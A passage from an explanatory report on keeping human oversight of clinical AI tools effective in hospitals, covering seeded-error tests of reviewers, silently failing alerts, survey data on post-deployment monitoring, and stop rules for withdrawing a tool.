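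Here *p* is 0.70, *n* is 60, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 57% to 80%, which excludes the promised 85%. If reviewers caught 85% of errors, they would catch 42 or fewer out of 60 only about once in 400 such tests.

The result doesn't show whether reviewers meet the hospital's 80% minimum, because the top of the interval is almost exactly 80%. With 240 seeded errors and the same 70% catch rate, the interval would narrow to between 64% and 75%. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many seeded errors. Preparing 240 realistic errors and tracking each one safely would take much more work than reviewing them, which would take 12 hours at three minutes each.

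Small samples also make trends hard to see. If reviewers caught 48 of 60 seeded errors in one quarter and 42 of 60 in the next, the true change could be anything from a fall of 25 percentage points to a rise of five. This is a good reason to look for a lasting fall, as Ray and colleagues do. The hospital can combine results from several quarters if the errors remain about equally difficult.

### Keeping the tests realistic and fair

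Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. An altered dose might appear in a slightly different font, or the same few errors might recur every month. Airport screeners can likewise learn to recognise the artificial images if the collection is small. The hospital should therefore add new errors regularly. It should also spread them across ordinary shifts, including busy ones, because if it seeds errors only on quiet mornings, it will overestimate how many errors reviewers catch.

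The hospital can check whether reviewers recognize seeded errors as tests by comparing the two estimates of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 95% of seeded errors but a large blind second review suggests they catch only 70% of real ones, the tests are probably too easy. For urgent outputs, where a seeded error could delay a patient's care, the hospital can instead use simulated cases, as it did before go-live.

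Reviewers who know that some errors are tests may pay closer attention. That is good for patients, but it means the measured catch rate may apply only while the tests continue. A hospital that runs tests for one month a year shouldn't assume that reviewers are as careful during the other eleven.

If the hospital tests reviewers secretly, staff may stop trusting it and stop telling it about workarounds. It should tell reviewers that seeded errors exist, how it protects patients from them, and who will see the results, without revealing which outputs are tests. Reviewers should see their own results, while managers should see only the team's combined results.

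Small samples are another reason not to rank reviewers by how many seeded errors they catch. If six reviewers share 60 seeded errors, each sees about ten. A reviewer who catches seven could have a true catch rate anywhere from 40% to 89%, so a ranking would mostly reflect luck. It would also penalise people who work the hardest shifts. If almost everyone misses the same kind of error, managers should check the display before blaming the reviewers.

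Managers can detect some conduct from logs without seeding errors, such as a reviewer accepting hundreds of outputs after two seconds each. They should still ask why before deciding what to do, because the reviewer may have read the outputs in another window or been covering for two absent colleagues.

### Alerts that stop without anyone noticing

All five measures start with outputs the software produced, so none would reveal an output or alert that it should have produced but didn't. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) concluded that such failures are particularly difficult to detect and that malfunctions often last a long time.

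Healthcare Innovation's *CMIOs Report Frequent Clinical Decision Support Tool Malfunctions, Survey Finds* reports that researchers investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

| Alert | What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug | Another system changed its internal code for the drug. | The alert stopped. |
| Lead screening for children | Someone accidentally edited the rule. | The alert stopped. |
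| Various alerts in the health record | A software upgrade introduced a fault. | Many false alerts appeared. |
| Advice to start an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin | An outside system for classifying drugs malfunctioned. | The software recommended such drugs to patients already taking one. |

Clinicians can see a false alert and complain about it, but when an alert stops working, they see an ordinary screen and may assume that the patient's tests are up to date.

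Wright's team also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a health system's clinical software. Of the 29 who answered, 27 reported similar malfunctions. AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* reports that most respondents' organisations had at least one malfunction in the previous 12 months. The survey was small, and officers who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to reply.

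The problem persisted as hospitals replaced home-grown software with commercial products. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) described nine further cases from a range of healthcare organisations, some with false alerts and others with missing ones. A common cause was a badly drawn-up list of the ways patients take a drug. For example, a rule meant for drugs that circulate through the body might also include creams that act only on the skin.

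An alert that stops working can make a dashboard look better. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Eleven of these accounted for nearly half of all overrides between January and June 2023. Staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time and the others about 75% of the time. If all eleven had silently stopped working, the overall override rate would have dropped from roughly 84% to 75%, and a manager might have mistaken the failure for an improvement.

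Eight of the eleven alerts had high but steady numbers of overrides. One of them reminded doctors to verify the medicines a patient took at home. It appeared 303,166 times, and doctors took no action 99% of the time. An expert panel explained that it appeared whenever a doctor opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it. The alert came at the wrong time, so doctors who dismissed it weren't necessarily careless.

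The other three alerts had become much more frequent. One, which warned staff that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection, surged in April 2023. The panel of more than 30 experts wasn't familiar with this alert, and technical staff found no errors in its logic or recent changes to it. Interviews pointed to several causes, including the end of the hospital's universal masking policy for Covid-19, which a check of the software alone would have missed.

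The Mayo team's method works well for alerts that bother people. But it starts with the alerts that staff override most, so it could easily overlook one that has stopped firing. A hospital has to look for missing alerts directly.

Staff can find alerts that have stopped working by counting each type every day. If an alert appears 20 times a day on average, a day without one almost certainly means a fault. But if it appears once a week on average, there is about a 5% chance (*e*^−3) that it won't appear in a given three weeks even when it is working, so daily counts would be slow to reveal a fault. For rare alerts, staff can create a test patient record that should trigger the alert and check every month that it does. They should repeat the check after any update to the software or to a system that supplies its data.

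The hypothetical hospital can do the same for AI drafts by comparing the number of eligible patients with the number of drafts each day. It should compare them ward by ward, because a broken connection to one small ward might barely change the total.

### How many hospitals check

The latest national figures on local evaluation come from the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports them for hospitals that use machine learning or other predictive models in their record systems.

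| Evaluation | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% |
| Monitoring after implementation | No figure given | 58.1% |

The rates for accuracy and bias improved, but about four in ten hospitals still didn't report monitoring their models after implementation. The 58.1% that did may overstate how much monitoring happens. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asks what share of a hospital's predictive AI has been evaluated on local data, and researchers count the hospital if the answer is most or all. Hospitals report on themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and one brief analysis could justify the same answer as continuous monitoring. The survey also found that 16.8% of hospitals weren't sure who had developed their models, up from 1.0% a year earlier. It's hard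 to see how a hospital could monitor a model properly without knowing who developed it.

These figures cover predictive models, but hospitals have since quickly adopted generative AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of American hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share in 2024. The most common use was ambient documentation, at 73%. A hospital that checks its sepsis model carefully may never have checked whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted notes.

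Published evaluations of ambient scribes suggest that few hospitals have measured oversight after deployment. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) examined six peer-reviewed reports of real rollouts. Five systematically measured both efficiency and clinicians' satisfaction or burnout, but none systematically compared AI-generated notes with notes written by people. The largest covered about 2.5 million consultations over roughly a year, in which more than 7,000 doctors reportedly saved nearly 16,000 hours, or a little over two hours each. Without an equally careful count of errors, a hospital can't tell whether doctors saved that time by typing less or by spending less time checking the AI's notes.

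Ekstrom, working alone, chose the six reports and didn't aim to cover the whole literature. The organisations may also have run checks they didn't publish. But the article cites limited error analyses that found frequent omissions and lower accuracy in more complex consultations. It also found little evidence on consultations that involve several languages or an interpreter, so a hospital that holds many of these consultations should include extra examples of them in its own checks.

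Older research on decision support has a similar gap. Of the 67 papers that Newton and colleagues reviewed, 52% used surveys or questionnaires, but only 19% analysed data from the software and 7% observed clinicians at work. Much of what researchers know about long-term use therefore comes from clinicians' own accounts.

In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of what happens to clinical AI after it is built. They found only 18, even though they included studies of governance and of systems that ran without guiding care. Direct evidence from live monitoring was limited, came mostly from rich countries and skewed towards radiology. They excluded regulators' databases and hospitals' unpublished reports, so more monitoring probably takes place than they found.

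Buyers seldom have evidence about patients' health to rely on either. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials and publications on every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

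*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports that in a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after deployment, though nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing. The article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how its authors chose the studies or what they counted as oversight.

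*Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a scoping review published the previous month, covers a related subject, but nothing identifies it as the source. It found that studies described staff involvement inconsistently and often selectively, so a study might not mention continuing oversight that did exist. Yesil's headline overstates the reported finding, and a buyer shouldn't repeat the "none of 12" figure as established until someone identifies the review behind it.

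## Deciding what to do when oversight has weakened

Suppose four of the hypothetical hospital's six reviewers leave over a year and nobody replaces them. Managers raise the daily limit so that the wards still get all 600 outputs, and the two remaining reviewers spend 84 seconds on each instead of three minutes. In the next round of tests they catch 21 of 60 seeded errors, or 35%, which is below the 80% the hospital needs.

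Managers should find out why oversight has weakened before they choose a remedy. Here review times have collapsed, so the team needs fewer outputs to check or more reviewers. If the reviewers were taking their time but kept missing the same kind of error, a better display would probably help more than extra staff. If the tool had got worse after an update, the vendor would have to fix it.

| Response | What speaks for it | Main drawback | Who must act |
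|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce volume | It can start the same day and gives each output its three minutes. | Staff do the other cases by hand, so the savings shrink. | The manager who sets the daily limit |
| Redesign the review | It helps when reviewers have time but can't easily see the errors. | It may take months and need new software. | The vendor, with the reviewers |
| Add staff | The hospital can keep its original promise. | Hiring is slow and the cost recurs every year. | Whoever controls the budget |
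| Restrict use | It removes the tool where errors are most frequent or dangerous. | Staff have to run two processes side by side. | The clinical safety officer |
| Replace individual review | Reviewers stop spending hours on low-risk outputs. | Some errors take effect before anyone finds them. | The board, on the safety officer's advice |
| Withdraw the system | It ends the risk from new outputs. | Someone has to be able to do the work without it. | The board |

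Replacing individual review means relying on something else to limit the damage from errors, such as software that blocks impossible doses, a pharmacist's later check, or audits of a random sample. This option suits outputs whose errors are easy to correct and likely to be noticed. If the law or the vendor's instructions require a person to check every output, the hospital can't choose it on its own.

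### What happened when hospitals cut their alerts

Hospitals have more experience of cutting alerts than of repairing AI review. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) in Tennessee ran a competition called Clickbusters, in which volunteers reviewed alerts and recommended changes. Volunteers earned points and prizes according to their overall impact on the system (VUMC, 2022). This gave them a reason to cut too many alerts, but the final decisions were made by the programme's sponsors or clinical governance committees, who removed some alerts, changed when or for whom others appeared, and left some unchanged.

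*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (2022) reports that volunteers reviewed 84 alerts over two three-month rounds. The weekly number of alerts fell by more than 70,000, or 15.4%, which still left roughly 380,000. The researchers analysed the changes and the number of alerts, so the results don't show whether patients were safer.

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off every drug-interaction alert of "intermediate" severity and kept the "severe" ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, while the share of those orders that clinicians cancelled in response rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. These figures cover orders with a single alert,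 where the researchers could tell which alert the clinician was answering.

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |

The hospital had hoped that clinicians would pay more attention to the other alerts, but they accepted slightly fewer allergy alerts than before. The acceptance rate for drug interaction alerts rose, but clinicians may not have changed their behaviour. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced the same rise. The researchers couldn't separate the two groups in the earlier data, and they didn't measure harm to patients.

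A hospital can also rank its alerts, so that the dangerous ones look or behave differently. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe interaction warnings at the hospital that ranked its alerts, and 34% at the one that didn't. A hospital would also see 100% acceptance if its software blocked clinicians from continuing, so a buyer who wants to copy this result should ask whether they had a choice.

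The best evidence of a benefit closer to the patient comes from nine Dutch intensive care units, which switched in random order to a system that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, doctors gave 12% fewer of these combinations (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review, adds that patients had shorter stays in intensive care and that staff properly monitored more of the risky combinations they gave. But only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before the trial. The other four apparently gained alerts, so the result is clearer evidence for relevant alerts than for fewer alerts.

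Much of the remaining research is weak. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review, only 12 of 56 before-and-after studies accounted for seasonal effects.

Some alerts stay in use even though almost everyone ignores them. Al Wahsh and colleagues report that experts traced four of the Mayo Clinic's eight consistently overridden alerts to regulatory requirements. A committee can change the timing or wording of such an alert, but it might not be allowed to delete it. An AI buyer can face the same obstacle when it wants to drop a review step that no longer catches anything.

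### Comparing the options at the hypothetical hospital

The Bayview result suggests that reviewers who see fewer outputs won't necessarily check each one better. The hospital has some evidence that its reviewers will, because they caught 70% of seeded errors when they had three minutes for each output. The comparison below uses that figure and the 35% from hurried review. It also assumes that staff working by hand take four minutes per case and get 1% wrong, and that someone corrects every error a reviewer catches. It leaves out correction time. All these figures are invented.

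| Option | Wrong outputs caught per day | Errors that get through, including those made by hand | Staff hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried review of all 600 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 14 |
| Full review of a random 280, with 320 unread | 9.8 | 20.2 | 14 |
| Full review of 280 chosen to contain 80% of the errors, with 320 unread | 16.8 | 13.2 | 14 |
| Full review of all 600 by a larger team | 21 | 9 | 30 |
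| AI for 280 cases, all fully reviewed, and 320 cases by hand | 9.8 | 7.4 | 35 |
| No AI | None to catch | 6 | 40 |

The number of errors caught is a poor guide on its own. Reviewers catch 9.8 errors a day in two of the rows, but 20.2 get through in one and 7.4 in the other. The second figure is lower because doing 320 cases by hand avoids most of the errors the tool would have made in them.

With only 14 staff hours, hurried review of everything catches slightly more errors than full review of a random 280. Full review of the random 280 does better if hurried reviewers catch less than about 33% of errors. Selecting the 280 well makes more difference than choosing between these two options. A random 280 would contain 47% of the errors, and full review would beat hurried review with any selection method that raised this above 50%.

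To reach 80%, the hospital needs a way to rank outputs before anyone reads them. It could rank them by type, ward, length of the patient's record or a confidence score from the software. It would have to test the ranking on its own past cases and again after every update. It should also keep checking some of the outputs it doesn't select for review. Checking twenty of these a day would take an hour of the reviewers' time and cover 560 outputs in four weeks. About ten of those would be wrong if the ranking still worked, compared with 28 if it had become no better than chance.

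This approach fails when the dangerous outputs look ordinary. The EDPS warns that a system often can't recognise a case it is unfit to handle, and may have no way to pass it to a person. It cites the British symptom checker Babylon, which the health care regulator criticised in 2018 for failing to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. A tool that mistakes a heart attack for something minor is unlikely to prioritise that patient for review.

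The calculation also counts a misspelt name and a tenfold overdose as one error each. If the six errors a day outside the selected group include most of the overdoses, the hospital would have done better to review a different group. It should rank outputs by how likely an error is and how much harm it could do, even if reviewers then catch fewer errors overall.

All of the 14-hour options let through far more than the six errors a day that staff would make by hand. Compared with working by hand, hurried review saves 26 hours a day but lets through 13.5 more errors, or about one for every two hours saved. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the errors do to patients, and the board and the clinical safety officer should decide that rather than leave the two reviewers to settle it by working faster.

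### Whether to keep a human reviewer at all

These options make sense only if human review is worth repairing. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments should stop relying on it as protection. People defer to wrong advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode risk scores to detain people whose scores supported release, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

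If reviewers can't do the job, Green continues, requiring them does harm. It reassures the public about a system that may be too flawed to use, and it shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that an agency that needs frequent overrides to make an algorithm safe should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

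Green would replace this reliance on individuals with institutional review. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show by experiment that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. It would then publish a report of this justification and evidence, and seek approval through a process that includes the public. After adoption, it would keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm.

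A study described by the EDPS supports some of Green's pessimism. In experiments on hiring and lending, 1,400 professionals were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that wasn't. They tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

Defenders of individual review can reply that somebody must answer for each decision, and a patient harmed by a wrong output does need a named person who can explain it and put it right. But Detroit shows how easily the wrong person is held responsible, so the hospital could record who set the reviewers' workload as well as who accepted the output.

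Review also gives people a way to contest a decision. Green objects that a right to request human review after a decision puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or can't use it. Cigna, for example, reportedly expected few patients to appeal. Review before a decision takes effect doesn't depend on a complaint, which is an argument for keeping it wherever a wrong refusal could do serious harm.

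Rare, serious errors are perhaps the strongest reason to check every output rather than audit a sample. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains an error that could kill a patient. At 600 outputs a day, one would appear about every 17 days. An audit of 30 random outputs a day would include one only about once in 11 months, and probably too late to prevent harm. Reviewers who check everything and catch 70% of errors would stop most of them, if these errors are no harder to spot than others.

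Green's evidence comes largely from policing, courts and laboratory experiments, and some of it is positive. Green cites a child welfare service in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Reviewers of speech-recognition notes also removed most of the clinically significant errors. Green considers whether human oversight can be improved an open empirical question and rejects simply removing the human. So the disagreement is mainly about who has to prove what. Green would require evidence that review works before an agency adopts the system, and the acceptance test at the hypothetical hospital serves that purpose.

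Institutional review can become a formality too. NHS selection panels struggled with the volume of tender documents, and George Eliot Hospital completed its information governance but its monitoring lagged. A small organisation may also lack the expertise to judge the evidence. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* recommends a national safety infrastructure with the independence and authority to produce that evidence for policing. This would save each force from repeating the work, though local staff would still have to test their own reviewers.

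### Reviewing a system that outscores its reviewers

A human reviewer is hardest to justify when the AI is better at the task. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for doctors using textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

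A doctor who replaced the system's diagnosis after every disagreement would clearly make the results worse. A more selective reviewer might help. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers but spoils a share *w* of its right ones, review improves accuracy only if:

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *w*

When software is 83% accurate, a reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of its right answers has to correct more than 24% of its wrong ones to reduce the total number of errors. If the software is 99% accurate, the same reviewer adds more errors than they remove, even if they correct every wrong answer. Wrongful rejections matter more as software improves, and a hospital that measures only the share of errors its reviewers catch could miss the point at which the reviewers start to make things worse.

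The Microsoft results don't establish that hospitals have reached that point. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* explains that the system was compared with individual doctors, not specialist teams, and that the simulations didn't measure the quality of treatment or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which researchers will compare the system's assessments with doctors' independent ones. That should show which is more accurate with real patients, but it won't show whether a doctor who reviews the AI's diagnosis improves it.

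A doctor who is worse at diagnosis than the AI system can still check things the system may not know, such as whether the record belongs to the right patient, whether a test result is missing, and whether the patient wants the treatment. A hospital could ask reviewers to check these points and to send any disagreement about the diagnosis for a further test or a specialist's opinion. Reviewers could then raise doubts without overriding a correct diagnosis.

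Green similarly distinguishes decisions by how much discretion they need. If an algorithm is trustworthy and the decision follows settled rules, people may only need to supervise the algorithm, and too much involvement could make the decisions worse. If the decision involves weighing competing goals, people should lead, however accurate the algorithm is. By that standard, a hospital might let software lead in identifying a cancer, while a doctor and patient decide whether to treat it.

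### Stop rules and the cost of leaving

A contractual right to switch the tool off is of little use if managers argue for months about whether to exercise it. The hypothetical hospital can decide in advance what will trigger a response and who will order it.

| Finding | Response | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|
| An output takes effect without a reviewer's acceptance. | Switch the tool off until the cause is known. | The senior clinician on duty |
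| Too few reviewers are on duty to check the day's outputs properly. | Lower the limit that day and do the other cases by hand. | The shift manager |
| Reviewers catch 42 or fewer of 60 seeded errors in a quarter. | Cut the volume and look for the cause. | The clinical safety officer |
| The same thing happens in the next quarter. | Choose between more staff, narrower use and withdrawal. | The board |

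The threshold of 42 is a compromise between false alarms and missed declines. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, bad luck will trigger the rule in only about 4% of quarters. If their true catch rate has fallen to 60%, the rule will trigger in about 96% of quarters. At 70%, it will trigger in only slightly more than half of quarters, so the hospital should also look at several quarters together.

The people who decide whether to stop a tool shouldn't depend on its output to meet their targets. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. A manager with such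 a target would have had a strong reason to delay stopping the scheme.

A hospital also needs enough staff to stop using the tool. Doing all 600 cases by hand takes about six people, and the hypothetical hospital has two. If it switched the tool off, they could complete 210 cases, leaving 390 waiting. Even cutting the AI's share to 280 cases would require three more people to do the rest. The hospital let staff go because the tool saved time, and that has made its stop rules almost unusable.

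Leaving has other costs, such as remaining fees, data exports and new connections between systems. The money already spent on the tool shouldn't affect the decision, because the hospital can't recover it by continuing. The hospital does need to consider the roughly 1,750 errors that ninety days of hurried review would have let into patients' records. Checking all 54,000 outputs from that period would take 2,700 hours, so the hospital would have to start with those most likely to hurt someone, such as drug doses for patients still in treatment.

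The hospital can make it easier to stop using the AI later by having staff do 60 randomly chosen cases a day without it from the start. This would take four hours a day, keep some people in practice, and give the board an up-to-date error rate for work done by hand. The hospital would still need an agreement with a staffing agency or a neighbouring hospital to cover the other 540 cases a day if it had to stop using the AI suddenly.
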